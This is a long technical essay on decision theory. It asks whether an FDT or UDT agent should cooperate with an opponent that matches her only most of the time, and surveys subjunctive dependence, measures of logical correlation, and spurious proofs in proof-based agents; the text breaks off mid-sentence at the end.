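BOT^UDT always matches a UDT agent because it contains her program. A harder case is an opponent that runs a completely different algorithm and matches her only most of the time. A reader raised this case in the discussion of *Notes on "Can you control the past?"*, a set of comments on an essay by Joe Carlsmith. The agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent running "AlienDT". She knows only that, in this decision problem, AlienDT returns the same action as her own algorithm with high probability, say 0.9. The reader thought she should definitely cooperate, but had no idea how a theory like FDT could reach that conclusion.

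One participant answered that only the opponent's behavior matters, and had suggested the name "functional" instead of "algorithmic" decision theory for this reason. In the participant's example, Alice uses a logical decision theory, Bob uses an alien one, and they swap source code. If Alice can verify that Bob will do the same as she does, the only possible results are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so she cooperates. She doesn't need to read Bob's code if she is confident for some other reason about what he would do if she cooperated and if she defected.

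The reader replied that this didn't look like subjunctive dependence, because the two algorithms just happened to be correlated. Followers of every standard decision theory ask how Bob would behave if Alice did one thing or another, and the whole debate is about what that question means.

Another participant took "strongly correlated" to mean that the programs agree on a large fraction of all possible inputs. That would give the agent almost no information about the input in front of her. Suppose two programs face 900 choices between $1 and $100 and 100 Prisoner's Dilemmas. They could agree on 90% of the problems and still disagree in every Prisoner's Dilemma. The participant concluded that a match rate on its own implies nearly zero logical correlation in the agent's case, but that the correlation would be higher if the rate gave most weight to her actual situation. AlienDT's 0.9 does apply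 to the problem the agent faces, but it doesn't give her all the information she needs.

### The same function or a mere correlation

Subjunctive dependence, as Yudkowsky and Soares define it, requires only that two physical systems compute the same function, however they came to do so. If humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently, their calculators would still depend on the same sums, and two species might likewise arrive at the same decision theory. Different algorithms can also compute the same function, as mergesort and quicksort do. AlienDT could therefore compute the same function as the agent despite its separate origin and different algorithm, but she can't tell from the description whether it does.

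Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this dependence with causal dependence and mere correlation. A scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator shows, so she would have written something else if it had shown something else. Yudkowsky and Soares count this causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. But if the Paris calculator is pink and a calculator in Tokyo happens to be pink too, the colors are merely correlated. If the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. An FDT agent imagines changes in "all and only" the things that subjunctively depend on her decision procedure's output. If AlienDT's agreement with her is like the matching colors, the agent must treat AlienDT's move as fixed and therefore defect.

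Imperfect agreement doesn't rule out dependence. A cosmic ray might make one of two calculators show the wrong sum, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that such errors weaken the interdependence without eliminating it. Similarly, a program that runs the agent's function but reverses the result one time in ten would match her 90% of the time, and under FDT she would cooperate with it.

Reliable agreement can be hard to classify, as two examples in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) show. In the first, Death tells a traveler in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death has already predicted where she will be. He may have got his prediction from an appointment book, knowing nothing about how she thinks. Levinstein and Soares argue that if she considers the book reliable, she should regard its entry as dependent on her decision procedure.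 On this view, the book says "Damascus" because her procedure returns "stay".

In the other example, 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the predictor looks only at eye color. Levinstein and Soares deny that this prediction depends on a blue-eyed agent's algorithm, so FDT tells her to take both boxes. The book and the eye-color method could be equally accurate, but the book's entry would have been different if her procedure had returned "flee", while her eyes would have been blue whatever she decided. The description of AlienDT gives its accuracy but not the reason for it, so the agent can't tell which example it resembles.

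Neal applies the distinction to a smoking lesion that affects which decision rule people use. How an agent decides is then evidence about whether she has the lesion, but Neal thinks FDT should still recommend smoking.

Ordinary language has a similar ambiguity. "If the barometer falls, there will be a storm" is true because low pressure causes both, but pushing the needle down would not bring a storm. Gheorghiu's *In Defence of the Material Conditional* (2026) argues that the material conditional expresses a regularity, "B whenever A", under some background theory, rather than counterfactual dependence. The paper is about logic, not decision theory, but "if I cooperate, AlienDT will probably cooperate" can be read in the same two ways. A record of frequent agreement can support it as a regularity, but FDT requires it to be true as a statement about what would happen if I cooperated.

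### Supposing a different output

To evaluate that statement for both acts, the agent must make an impossible supposition, that her function returns something it doesn't return. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant, FDT′, that seems to avoid such suppositions but still requires one in Newcomb's problem. An FDT′ agent asks how she would do if she used each decision function on a list of candidates, and imitates the best one. Because the predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts the function she actually uses, she would have to imagine the predictor treating that function as though it behaved like the candidate.

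Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory.

Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, thinks that most agents can avoid the difficulty. "My decision algorithm" can refer to one particular function or to whichever algorithm the agent uses. On the second reading, the agent supposes only that she had used a different algorithm, which is possible. A predictor with a reliable indicator of people's algorithms would have noticed the difference, so she still takes one box. Kocurek argues that this reading suits humans, who rarely know their own algorithms. An agent has to suppose something impossible only if she is certain which function she runs and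 would remain certain whatever that function returned. He thinks this may be true of artificial agents that can read their own source code.

Kocurek's easier reading creates a problem for FDT, though, when the matching program exists by accident, as BOT^UDT does. On this reading, a player with a different algorithm would have faced the same program, so the program's move stays fixed and the player should defect. AlienDT's move stays fixed for the same reason.

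Kocurek surveys several accounts for agents that do need impossible suppositions. Some philosophers add impossible worlds to the usual theory, in which a counterfactual is about the possible worlds most similar to ours. Others add mathematical facts to causal graphs as though they could vary. Kocurek favors treating the supposition as a change in what words mean. The agent considers reinterpretations that would make "my function returns 'defect'" true, then checks what else they make true.

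This also helps Kocurek answer a worry that Schwarz raises. If an agent supposes a contradiction, a statement and its negation could both get probability 1, although the axioms of probability require their probabilities to add up to 1. Kocurek replies that the agent's word "not" can change meaning under the supposition, while the theorist who states the axioms keeps the ordinary meaning. He grants that there are a vast number of reinterpretations and that only the context can determine which are reasonable.

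The essay *Contaminated Worlds Theory* illustrates how much this choice matters by listing five ways to suppose that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. For example, addition might work differently for this one pair of numbers, "1048" might name some other number, or the laws of arithmetic might fail so badly that no number equals itself. Supposing that FDT recommends taking two boxes is ambiguous in the same way. FDT might give a different recommendation only in this problem, or it might be a different procedure altogether. An agent facing AlienDT would also have to decide whether any of these changes extends to an algorithm that isn't hers.

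The essay's proposed solution starts from another of Schwarz's objections, that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Its author suggests discarding every supposition from which one can prove everything, which would leave only the act that FDT really recommends. He calls the idea speculative and says it probably won't work.

The proposal is also circular, because FDT's recommendation is supposed to come from comparing the suppositions, and an agent who discards all but one has nothing to compare it with.

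### What a 90% match rate leaves open

Let p be the probability that the opponent cooperates if the agent cooperates, and r the probability that the opponent cooperates if the agent defects. With the payoffs of the twin dilemma, cooperation has an expected payoff of p × $1,000,000, and defection has an expected payoff of r × $1,000,000 + $1,000. So cooperation is better when p − r is greater than 0.001.

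If the opponent matches the agent with probability q whichever act she chooses, then p = q and r = 1 − q. Cooperation is better when 2q − 1 > 0.001, or q > 0.5005. At q = 0.9, cooperation is worth $900,000 and defection $101,000.

But two programs can also match 90% of the time if each independently cooperates with probability of about 0.947. They both cooperate with probability 0.947², or about 0.897, and both defect with probability 0.053², or about 0.003. Here p and r are both 0.947, so cooperation is worth about $947,000 and defection is worth $1,000 more.

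The table compares the two cases over 10,000 games. In the first case, it assumes that the agent cooperates half the time.

| | Match probability is 0.9 for either act | Independent programs |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 4,500 | 8,972 |
| **Only the agent cooperates** | 500 | 500 |
| **Only the opponent cooperates** | 500 | 500 |
| **Both defect** | 4,500 | 28 |
| **Opponent's cooperation rate when the agent cooperates** | 90% | 94.7% |
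| **Opponent's cooperation rate when the agent defects** | 10% | 94.7% |

The programs disagree in 1,000 games in both cases. The cases differ only in how the 9,000 matches divide between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. An agent who knows only that AlienDT matches her 90% of the time can't work out p and r, so the reader was too quick to say that she should definitely cooperate.

Even EDT defects against the independent program, because the agent's choice is no evidence about its move.

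Two players' probabilities of cooperating can be linked even when their random draws are independent. Suppose the same reasoning leads both players to cooperate with probability 0.947, and each then makes her own random draw. If that reasoning had led to some other probability, both players would have used that one, so both should cooperate for certain, as a UDT agent does against MBOT^UDT. *A case for cooperation* treats players who converge on the same mixed strategy as a separate case, between exact clones and players whose strategies have some known correlation.

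Conditional probabilities alone do not determine what an FDT agent should do. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that the opponent computes her function and a 20% chance that it picks a move at random. The opponent then matches her move with probability 0.9, whether she cooperates or defects, and FDT and EDT both recommend cooperation. But if the same conditional probabilities reflect only a correlation, FDT treats the opponent's chance of cooperating as the same whichever move she makes. If that chance is one half, cooperation is worth $500,000 and defection $501,000, so FDT recommends defection.

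Levinstein and Soares give an example in which an FDT agent ignores a perfect correlation. A homeowner hears a rumor that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether this is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. Once she has the letter, paying would be proof that she has no termites, so an EDT agent pays. An FDT agent refuses, because her decision affects whether she gets the letter but not whether she has termites.

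### What past agreement shows

An agent who can't read her opponent's code may still have seen some of its earlier answers. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that it is a copy of her, and otherwise expects it to answer yes-or-no questions at random. A copy always gives the answer she would give, while a random program does so half the time. The odds that the opponent is a copy therefore start at 1 to 99 and double with each match.

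| Matches so far | Probability of a copy | Probability of matching next time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50.5% |
| 1 | 2% | 51% |
| 5 | 24% | 62% |
| 7 | 56% | 78% |
| 10 | 91% | 96% |

A single mismatch would rule out an exact copy.

How much evidence she needs depends on the payoffs. In the twin dilemma, she should cooperate even before the first match, because cooperation is worth $505,000 and defection $496,000. Cooperating loses her only $1,000, which is outweighed by even a small chance that her choice controls whether she gets $1,000,000. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, she should cooperate only if the probability that she faces a copy exceeds one half, so she would defect after six matches and cooperate after seven.

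The calculation also depends on how often an unrelated program would match her. If the questions were easy enough for unrelated programs to match her 90% of the time, ten matches would raise the probability of a copy from 1% to only about 3%. If the questions were sums that every working program gets right, the matches would leave the probability at 1%.

*Can subjunctive dependence emerge from a simplicity prior* suggests how an agent might learn from observation that two systems share a function. The agent's model of the world can then store the function once instead of twice, so a prior that favors short descriptions would favor the shared function. Ten matching yes-or-no answers take ten bits to store once and twenty to store twice. If every bit saved doubles a hypothesis's probability, the saving favors a shared source by a factor of 1,024, the same factor by which ten matches raise the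 odds of a copy. But a shorter description shows only that the answers follow a common pattern, not that the opponent's next answer would change if the agent's did.

### Twins who differ slightly

AlienDT is an extreme case, but strictly speaking, even an agent's near-twin runs a different algorithm. Levinstein and Soares describe the twin as running "(a close approximation of) my algorithm" and say the FDT agent cooperates. Kollin, in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, objects that they don't explain why a close approximation is enough.

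Kollin considers two agents who accept the same updateless theory. He thinks of the ideal version of the theory as an enormous table that gives an action for every possible situation. Real agents can't compute this table, so they approximate it, for example by averaging over random samples or by using rules of thumb for plans that are too complex to work out. Two agents will hardly ever do this in exactly the same way. His argument then runs as follows:

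1. The agents' approximations are different algorithms, so each needs its own node in the graph.
2. Both nodes depend on the ideal theory, but neither depends on the other.
3. An FDT agent intervenes on the output of her own approximation. This changes neither the ideal theory nor the other agent's move.
4. Against a fixed move, defection pays more, so both agents defect.

With conditional probabilities, by contrast, if the agent's approximation returns "cooperate", this is evidence that the ideal theory recommends cooperation, and therefore that the other agent will cooperate too. Kollin concludes that people who want an updateless theory to cooperate with similar opponents should base it on conditional probabilities rather than logical counterfactuals.

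Suppose each agent independently follows the ideal theory with probability 0.947, and the theory seems equally likely to recommend either act. The agents then match with probability 0.9, whichever act the first one chooses. Cooperation therefore has the higher expected value when calculated with conditional probabilities. In FDT's calculation, the other agent cooperates with probability 0.5 whatever the first one does, so defection is better by $1,000.

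Kollin also requires that nothing "screen off" the correlation, which limits his argument more than it might seem to. If the agent already knew that the ideal theory recommends cooperation, her own move would give her no further evidence about the other agent's. Each would cooperate independently with probability 0.947, as in the right-hand column of the table, and defecting would have the higher expected utility when calculated with conditional probabilities. If their errors are independent, the evidential agents therefore cooperate only while they are unsure what their own theory recommends.

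Kollin also answers the objection, among others, that the agents might be using exactly the same approximation. He replies that there are probably infinitely many ways to approximate a theory, so the probability of this is too small to matter. Whether it is too small depends on the payoffs. In the twin dilemma, a probability just over 0.1% would be enough to matter, but with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 it would have to exceed one half.

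Another objection is that the agents might follow the ideal theory exactly in simple problems, such as the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, and approximate it only in harder ones. Kollin replies that they would have to draw the line between simple and hard problems in exactly the same place, or they would be computing different tables. This reply is less convincing, because Yudkowsky and Soares's formula intervenes on the function's output for the agent's own observations, so what the two agents would do in other problems shouldn't matter. Kollin adds, more convincingly, that few real situations are simple enough for anyone to follow the ideal theory exactly.

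An agent might also choose as though she were setting the output of the ideal theory, since the other agent's approximation depends on it. Kollin thinks that two such agents would still defect. Each would expect the other to imagine that it was the ideal theory playing against itself, and therefore to cooperate. Each would then try to exploit this.

He concedes that conditional probabilities don't guarantee cooperation either. If two developers start their AI systems from different basic principles and let them improve on their own, the systems' choices may end up only weakly correlated. He also mentions Troll Bridge, a logical counterpart of the smoking lesion, and says people usually think the version with logical counterfactuals gets it right. The termite letter is less of a problem for his proposal, because an updateless agent chooses her policy as though the letter hadn't arrived, and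 without the letter, a policy of paying is no evidence about termites.

One reader replied that Kollin takes the rules for logical nodes too seriously. On this view, people add such nodes to a causal model because they help to predict the effects of an agent's decision, and agents who care about different things may draw them differently. An agent could then use one node for herself and her near-twin, with some allowance for error, and under FDT she would cooperate. She would not need an exact match, but would need a way to judge which algorithms are similar enough to share a node. The match rate can't be that test, because two independent programs can also agree 90% of the time.

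## Measuring logical correlation by how programs compute

An agent who wants to treat her near-twin as partly under her control needs to know how much control she has. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that exact copies are 100% under an agent's "logical control" and that this control should drop off sharply as programs become less alike. They leave open how this would work.

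How fast control drops off can change what the agent should do. Suppose she has 30% control over her near-twin. She should cooperate in the twin dilemma, where anything over 0.1% is enough, but she should defect if the payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0, because she would then need more than 50% control to justify cooperating.

*Logical Correlation*, a forum post by niplav, tries to quantify logical correlation. Niplav would still cooperate with a twin whose right index fingernail was slightly longer, although the twin would strictly be a different algorithm. Niplav then imagines a program that returns the same outputs as niplav for completely different reasons, so that a slight change of input would make its output radically different. Niplav's intuition is that this program and niplav are not very similar. A good measure should therefore rate the twin as close to niplav and the program as distant.

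### Comparing the steps

Niplav represents a program as a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes one cell of a tape at a time. The tape holds zeros and ones, and whatever is on it when the machine halts counts as the output. The formula compares two programs' final tapes, then works backward through the steps that led to them:

score = d(o₁, o₂) + 1 − exp(−S)

S = Σ γᵏ · d(t₁[l₁ − k], t₂[l₂ − k]), for k from 1 up to the number of steps in the shorter run

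- o₁ and o₂ are the two outputs, and d is the distance between two tapes.
- t₁[l₁ − k] is the first program's tape k steps before it halts, and likewise for the second program.
- γ is a discount, which makes the steps near the end count for more than the early ones.
- exp(−S) is 1 if all the steps match, and gets closer to 0 as they differ more.

The score is 0 for a program and its exact copy. A lower score means a higher logical correlation.

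For example, suppose the tape has two cells and starts as 10. The first cell holds a piece of information about the game, and the second is for the program's move, with 1 for "cooperate" and 0 for "defect". The agent's program reads the first cell, copies it into the second, and then clears the first. Let d be the number of cells in which two tapes differ, and let γ be one half.

| Compared with the agent's program | Tape after each step | Score |
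|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 10, 11, 01 | 0 |
| Program that always cooperates | 00, 01, 01 | 0.53 |
| Copy that waits one step before halting | 10, 11, 01, 01 | 0.53 |
| Near-twin that writes the opposite move | 10, 10, 00 | 1.39 |

The program that always cooperates has the same output as the agent's program but takes different steps:

1. The outputs are both 01, so d(o₁, o₂) = 0.
2. One step before the end, the tapes are 11 and 01. They differ in one cell, which adds ½ to S.
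3. Two steps before the end, the tapes are 10 and 00, which adds ¼. The starting tapes are the same.
4. S is therefore 0.75, exp(−0.75) is about 0.47, and the score is 0 + 1 − 0.47 = 0.53.

The near-twin takes similar steps but has a different output:

1. The outputs are 01 and 00, so d(o₁, o₂) = 1.
2. One step before the end, the tapes are 11 and 10, which adds ½ to S. The earlier tapes are the same.
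3. exp(−0.5) is about 0.61, so the score is 1 + 1 − 0.61 = 1.39.

The formula therefore puts the agent closer to a CooperateBot that ignores the information than to a program that uses it exactly as she does and then outputs the opposite move. This holds for any discount and however different the CooperateBot's steps are, because differences in steps always add less than 1 to the score, while a difference in output adds at least 1. Two programs with the same output will always score lower than two programs with different outputs.

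Niplav deliberately included this in a list of desired properties, but had doubts because of a program that runs the agent's algorithm and then flips every bit of the result. Niplav thought the agent would have far more control over this program than over one that reached her output in some other way, but accepted the property for the time being. As a result, the formula gives a good score to a program that matches the agent's output for unrelated reasons, even though niplav wanted to rate such a program as dissimilar.

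The score also depends on which move the agent makes. If her program had written the opposite move, as the near-twin does, its score with the CooperateBot would have been 1.71 instead of 0.53. To choose between two moves, she needs to know what the opponent would do in each case. But the formula gives her only one number, and she can't calculate it until she has both programs' outputs. Niplav would prefer a measure that doesn't require running the programs.

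Timing causes smaller problems. The copy that waits one step before halting gets the same score as the CooperateBot, because the delay pairs each of its steps with the wrong step of the original. Niplav suggests adding a penalty when one run is longer than the other. A single extra step would carry a penalty of 2, which would put the waiting copy further from the agent than the near-twin that does the opposite.

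Niplav describes the formula as a pseudometric, meaning a distance that can be zero between different programs. For example, if one program moves left then right, another moves right then left, and both then write a 1 and halt, the distance between them is zero. A pseudometric must also satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that going from one program to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. Niplav wants this property but doesn't prove it, and the version without the penalty lacks it. Suppose two long programs do different work, restore the tape to its starting state, and then do exactly what a short program does. Because the sum stops at the length of the shorter run, the short program is at distance zero from both long programs, but they are not at distance zero from each other.

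### Comparing what influences the output

Niplav's second formula is meant to measure which parts of the tape influence the output. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Each member's share is the average amount by which their joining changes the winnings, over all the orders in which the members could join. In niplav's version, the members are the cells of the tape at a given moment, and the winnings are one chosen bit of the output. A cell joins by having its bit flipped before the program continues.

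On the starting tape in the example, flipping the first cell would make the agent's program defect. The output bit would fall from 1 to 0, so the first cell has a Shapley value of −1. The second cell has a value of 0 because the program overwrites it. For the program that always cooperates, both cells have a value of 0. The Shapley values therefore show that one program uses its information and the other does not, which is hard to see from the tapes alone.

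The formula lists these values for each step of both programs and adds up the differences between the lists. It then converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, as before, and adds 1 if the chosen output bits differ. So a coincidental match still scores closer than any program that returns a different bit. The near-twin does badly here too, because flipping its first cell would raise its output from 0 to 1, which gives the cell a value of +1. This is further from the agent's −1 than the CooperateBot's 0 is.

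One reason for the new formula was a problem with reversed tapes. Two programs that always step in opposite directions are mirror images and should be highly correlated. But under the first formula, the mirror image of the agent's program in the example scores 2.53, worse than anything in the table. To fix this, Niplav rearranges one program's cells in whatever way makes the lists match best, using the same rearrangement for the whole run.

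Niplav dislikes this remedy because some rearrangements are so arbitrary that two programs that match only after them don't seem similar. Adding a penalty for each swap of two cells would fix this but bring back the original problem. Reversing a tape of 100 cells takes 50 swaps, so mirror images would again look very different.

The order of steps causes a similar problem, which niplav could not solve "without even more ugly hacks". Suppose one program computes the left half of its output and then the right half, and another computes both halves in the same way but starts with the right. The formula compares work on the left half with work on the right half, so it measures little similarity between the programs. Under Yanofsky's definition, by contrast, swapping the order of two unrelated processes leaves the algorithm unchanged.

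The calculation would also be slow. An exact Shapley value for 30 cells requires running the program with every combination of flips, which is more than a billion runs for each step, and some of those runs might never halt.

### Bisimilarity, graphs and mutual information

Computer scientists already use a relation called bisimilarity to compare how systems behave step by step. Two systems are bisimilar if each can match every step the other takes and they are still bisimilar afterwards. Niplav objects that two programs are either bisimilar or not, whereas logical correlation should come in degrees. At best, bisimilarity would identify some more programs that are certain to be highly correlated.

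A yes-or-no relation can still be enough for cooperation. Nakayama's *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* generalizes Howard's self-recognizing program to a "kinship-recognizing program", which cooperates with similar programs as well as with copies of itself. A kinship-recognizing program is defined self-referentially, as one that can recognize its opponent as a kinship-recognizing program. But as with the row of slightly edited players, the agent has to stop cooperating abruptly at some point as its opponents become less similar to it.

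Niplav then suggests, without developing the idea, translating each program into a causal graph and comparing the graphs, for example by counting the changes needed to turn one into the other. A commenter on the post made a similar proposal, starting from a more abstract description of each program's logic. An early theoretical paper on *causal nets* treats computation itself as basic, so that results don't depend on a particular kind of machine. Graphs would avoid both problems that niplav couldn't solve. Reversing the tape doesn't change which step depends on which, and independent halves of a computation have no arrows between them, so their order doesn't matter.

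In the example, the agent's program and the near-twin both have an arrow from the information to the move, but the CooperateBot does not. Comparing arrows would put the near-twin closest to the agent, which is what the agent needs. But two sorting programs whose outputs match on every input can have very different graphs, and an agent may control the output of both.

Another candidate is mutual information, which measures how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Niplav would start both programs on many different tapes and calculate the mutual information between their histories, and "won't be surprised" if this turns out to be the right measure. In the example, suppose the first cell is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and compare the programs' moves:

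| Compared with the agent's program | Niplav's first formula (lower is closer) | Arrow from information to move | Mutual information between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0 | yes | 1 bit |
| Program that always cooperates | 0.53 | no | 0 bits |
| Near-twin that writes the opposite move | 1.39 | yes | 1 bit |

Comparing the moves is safer than comparing the whole histories. If a program always cooperated but left the first cell unchanged, its history would share a full bit with the agent's just because both tapes held the same information.

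Niplav sees two disadvantages to using mutual information. Estimating it takes many runs, and it requires inputs that can vary, while niplav wanted to compare programs as fixed objects. The second disadvantage makes the measure useless for constant programs. Their outputs never vary, so even a constant program and its exact copy have zero mutual information.

A commenter suggested measuring the length of the shortest program that turns one computation into the other, for example by producing the opponent's output when given the agent's. One could also supply all of the agent's intermediate steps, or measure running time instead of length. This measure works well for programs that reverse the agent's output, because "flip every bit" is a short instruction. But the commenter thought that all these versions made bad distances and that they ignored the process of computation unless someone added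 it separately. They are also of little use for a single choice between cooperating and defecting, because a program that prints "cooperate" is already so short that having the agent's output hardly helps.

### Informativeness under logical uncertainty

Mutual information fails for constant programs because it treats their outputs as known once their inputs are known. An agent who hasn't finished deliberating is still uncertain about such outputs. *Speculations on information under logical uncertainty* (TsviBT, 2016) defines a measure that relies on this uncertainty. It uses an algorithm, called a predictor, that assigns probabilities to the possible outputs of computations, given a list K of known outputs. Computation X is informative about computation Y to the extent that adding X's output to K changes the predictor's probabilities for Y.

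One can measure the change, for example, by how much entropy (the predictor's remaining uncertainty, in bits) falls, or by averaging over X's possible outputs, which gives the amount the predictor should expect to learn.

TsviBT's main example shows how this differs from ordinary information. X and Y are two unrelated, difficult computations that each return 0 or 1, and the predictor thinks 0 and 1 are equally likely for each. Z runs both and returns 1 if their outputs differ. In ordinary information theory, learning Y's output gives no information about Z, because X is still equally likely to return 0 or 1. But a predictor with limited time can now stop working on Y and use all its time on X. Its probability for the correct value of Z might rise from 0.5 to 0.8, which lowers the entropy from 1 bit to about 0.72.

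This measure gives sensible results for the disputed cases. Before the agent has decided, a predictor that learns her exact copy's output also learns hers. It learns just as much from a program that always returns the opposite of her output. It learns nothing about her output from CooperateBot, whose output it already knew, or from an unrelated program that happens to cooperate because some large number is prime.

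TsviBT had other uses in mind, such as recognizing when parts of two different models of the world serve the same function, and doubted that the idea would work as stated. One hope was that Rice's theorem is "mostly false" in practice, because it may be possible to work out most of what most programs do.

The measure depends heavily on the predictor. If the predictor can compute Y, it has no uncertainty left, so nothing is informative about Y, not even a copy of Y. Giving the predictor less time doesn't fully solve this, because it needs more time to read the list K as K grows, and eventually it has enough to compute Y directly. Two predictors may also use X's output in different ways and so give different values for how informative it is.

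Decision theory adds a further difficulty, because the agent has to consider outputs that she doesn't return. TsviBT warns that a predictor given a false output for X might not revise its estimate of Y, and might instead treat X as behaving strangely and no longer related to Y. An agent who supposes that she defects needs to know whether her twin would then defect too, and the predictor may get this wrong. She can't check its answer by experience, since only one of her outputs ever occurs.

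Even a perfect measure of informativeness would capture only what the agent could learn about the other program. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* distinguishes this from logical causation. Kollin counts two statements as logically correlated if learning one gives some evidence about the other, perhaps because they have a common cause. One statement logically causes another, very roughly, if a reasoner proves it first and uses it to prove the other. Kollin admits to not having a firm grip on either notion. A high correlation isn't enough for an FDT agent, as in Kollin's case of the two approximations.

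### Negative correlation and shared computations

One reader of *Logical Correlation* asked why the measure should be a distance. Ordinary correlation can be positive, negative or zero. It is highest between a statement and itself, lowest between a statement and its negation, and changes sign if one of the two statements is negated. A distance runs only from near to far, so if "far" means unrelated, it cannot represent programs that reliably do the opposite, such as the near-twin in the example.

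An agent needs to distinguish a predictor whose method has nothing to do with hers, which she should ignore, from one that always predicts the opposite of what she does, which she can use. Niplav's formulas give both high scores if their outputs differ from hers. Mutual information distinguishes them, but it has no sign either, so the agent would still have to find out whether the other program agrees with her or does the opposite.

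Nesov objected to the whole approach in the same discussion. In his view, programs almost never control each other, but coordinate by agreeing to follow a third program, identical for both, which he calls a "contract". When two programs have access to each other's code, they can work out what contract they might share and decide to follow it before either knows what it will return. Many contracts may apply at once, each with a weak influence on several agents, and Nesov counts social norms among them. The two calculators on Mars and Venus fit this description, because neither controls the other and both follow arithmetic.

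On this view, the agent should ask which computations she shares with another program and how much influence each of them has. The overall similarity of the two programs doesn't matter. Suppose two players have almost nothing in common, but each lets the same small program choose her move 10% of the time and otherwise defects. With the payoffs of the twin dilemma, the results for each player are as follows:

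- If the shared program returns "cooperate", she expects 0.1 × $1,000,000 from the other player's cooperation and 0.9 × $1,000 from her own defection, or $100,900.
- If it returns "defect", both players always defect and she gets $1,000.

The shared program should therefore return "cooperate", even though the two players' full code is very different. It needs little information about either player beyond how much influence each gives it. Two programs whose outputs match by coincidence have no such shared program, so their agreement gives neither a reason to cooperate.

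This replaces the problem of measuring similarity with the problem of deciding whether to follow a contract. A player who ignores the contract while the other follows it gets $101,000, which is $100 more than if she had followed it too. Nesov thinks agents should commit to a contract before they know its output and then abide by whatever it returns. A CDT agent who takes the other player's move as fixed would still ignore the contract, for the same reason she defects against her twin.

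## What follows when an agent proves its own output

An agent that is still deliberating can tell its twin from CooperateBot by how it would prove each equality. This test fails once the agent has a proof of what it will do. Suppose an agent, A, has proved A() = C, where C means "cooperate". Since A also knows that CooperateBot returns C, it can conclude that A() = CooperateBot(). It can prove in the same way that its output equals that of any other program it knows returns C, including one that cooperates because some very large number is prime.

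The agent could already prove A() = Twin(). It has now also proved A() = CooperateBot(), and the two equations don't show how the agent proved them.

| Statement | Can A prove it before it has proved A() = C? | Can A prove it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| A() = Twin() | yes | yes |
| A() = CooperateBot() | no | yes |
| If A() = D, then Twin() = D | yes | yes |
| If A() = D, then CooperateBot() = D | no | yes |
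| If A() = D, then Twin() = C | no | yes |

The last row follows from the agent's proof that A() ≠ D, not from any equality. That proof lets it prove the material conditional "if A() = D, then Q" for any Q. So it can prove that if it defects, its twin defects, and also that if it defects, its twin cooperates. It can prove that if it defects against CooperateBot, it gets $1,001,000, which is correct, but it can also prove that it gets $1,000, or that it gets $1 billion. An agent that acts on such conditionals might do anything, depending on which ones it happens to use.

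In a small example of the problem from Soares and Fallenstein, the acts High, Med and Low lead to outcomes of 3, 2 and 1. Their proof-based algorithm, which searches for a proof of the best outcome first, has to find the best act for a program that always returns Low. The program provably doesn't return Med, so "if it returns Med, the outcome is 3" is provable. If the algorithm happens to check Med before High, it outputs Med as the best act. In their longer paper, Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether such a program has options at all, and whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

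### The five-and-ten problem

Vacuous conditionals can also mislead an agent that starts with no proof of its own output. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) describes an agent that can take $5 or $10 and gets whatever it takes. Like Slepnev's agent, it searches for proofs of what each act pays and chooses the act with the higher payoff. There are short proofs that taking $5 pays $5 and that taking $10 pays $10, but the agent may first find a proof of a misleading vacuous conditional.

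Let S be the sentence "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0". Suppose the agent knows enough about its own search to be sure that, if S has a proof, it will find that proof before any proof that taking $10 pays some other amount, and will act on it. It can then reason as follows:

1. Assume that S is provable.
2. The agent finds the proof. Since $5 is more than $0, it takes $5.
3. By the world's code, an agent that takes $5 gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
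4. The agent doesn't take $10, so the second half of S is vacuously true.
5. So if S is provable, S is true. This conclusion follows from the code of the agent and the world, so the agent's axioms prove it.
6. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.

The agent therefore finds a proof of S, takes $5, and ends up with $5 less than it could have had. Both halves of S are true, and the agent gets what it expected. Its false impression is only about the $10, and nothing ever contradicts that impression because the agent doesn't take the $10.

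The same six steps can make an agent cooperate with CooperateBot if S is replaced by "if I cooperate, I get $1,000,000, and if I defect, I get $1,000". If the agent would find a proof of this sentence first and act on it, the sentence is provable, and the agent gives up $1,000 for nothing. Its output then matches CooperateBot's, as the sentence would lead one to expect, but only because the agent believed the sentence.

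The argument depends mostly on step 2. Benson-Tilsen points out that an agent can't always infer from the existence of a proof that it will find the proof in time. If it always could, a parallel argument would prove that the agent takes the $10, and arithmetic would be inconsistent. The problem comes from the agent's knowledge of the order in which it searches for proofs.

Benson-Tilsen works out exactly which orders of checking payoffs are dangerous for one class of agents. Each agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any statement has a proof in Peano arithmetic. For each act, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. It then takes the act with the highest recorded payoff. Benson-Tilsen proves that the recorded payoff is always either the true one or the first one checked. If the agent can prove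 a wrong payoff for an act, it can prove two payoffs for that act, so it can prove that it won't take the act. It can then prove any payoff for that act, including the first one it checks.

His theorem gives these results for the five-and-ten problem if the possible payoffs are $0, $5 and $10 and the agent breaks ties in favor of taking $10:

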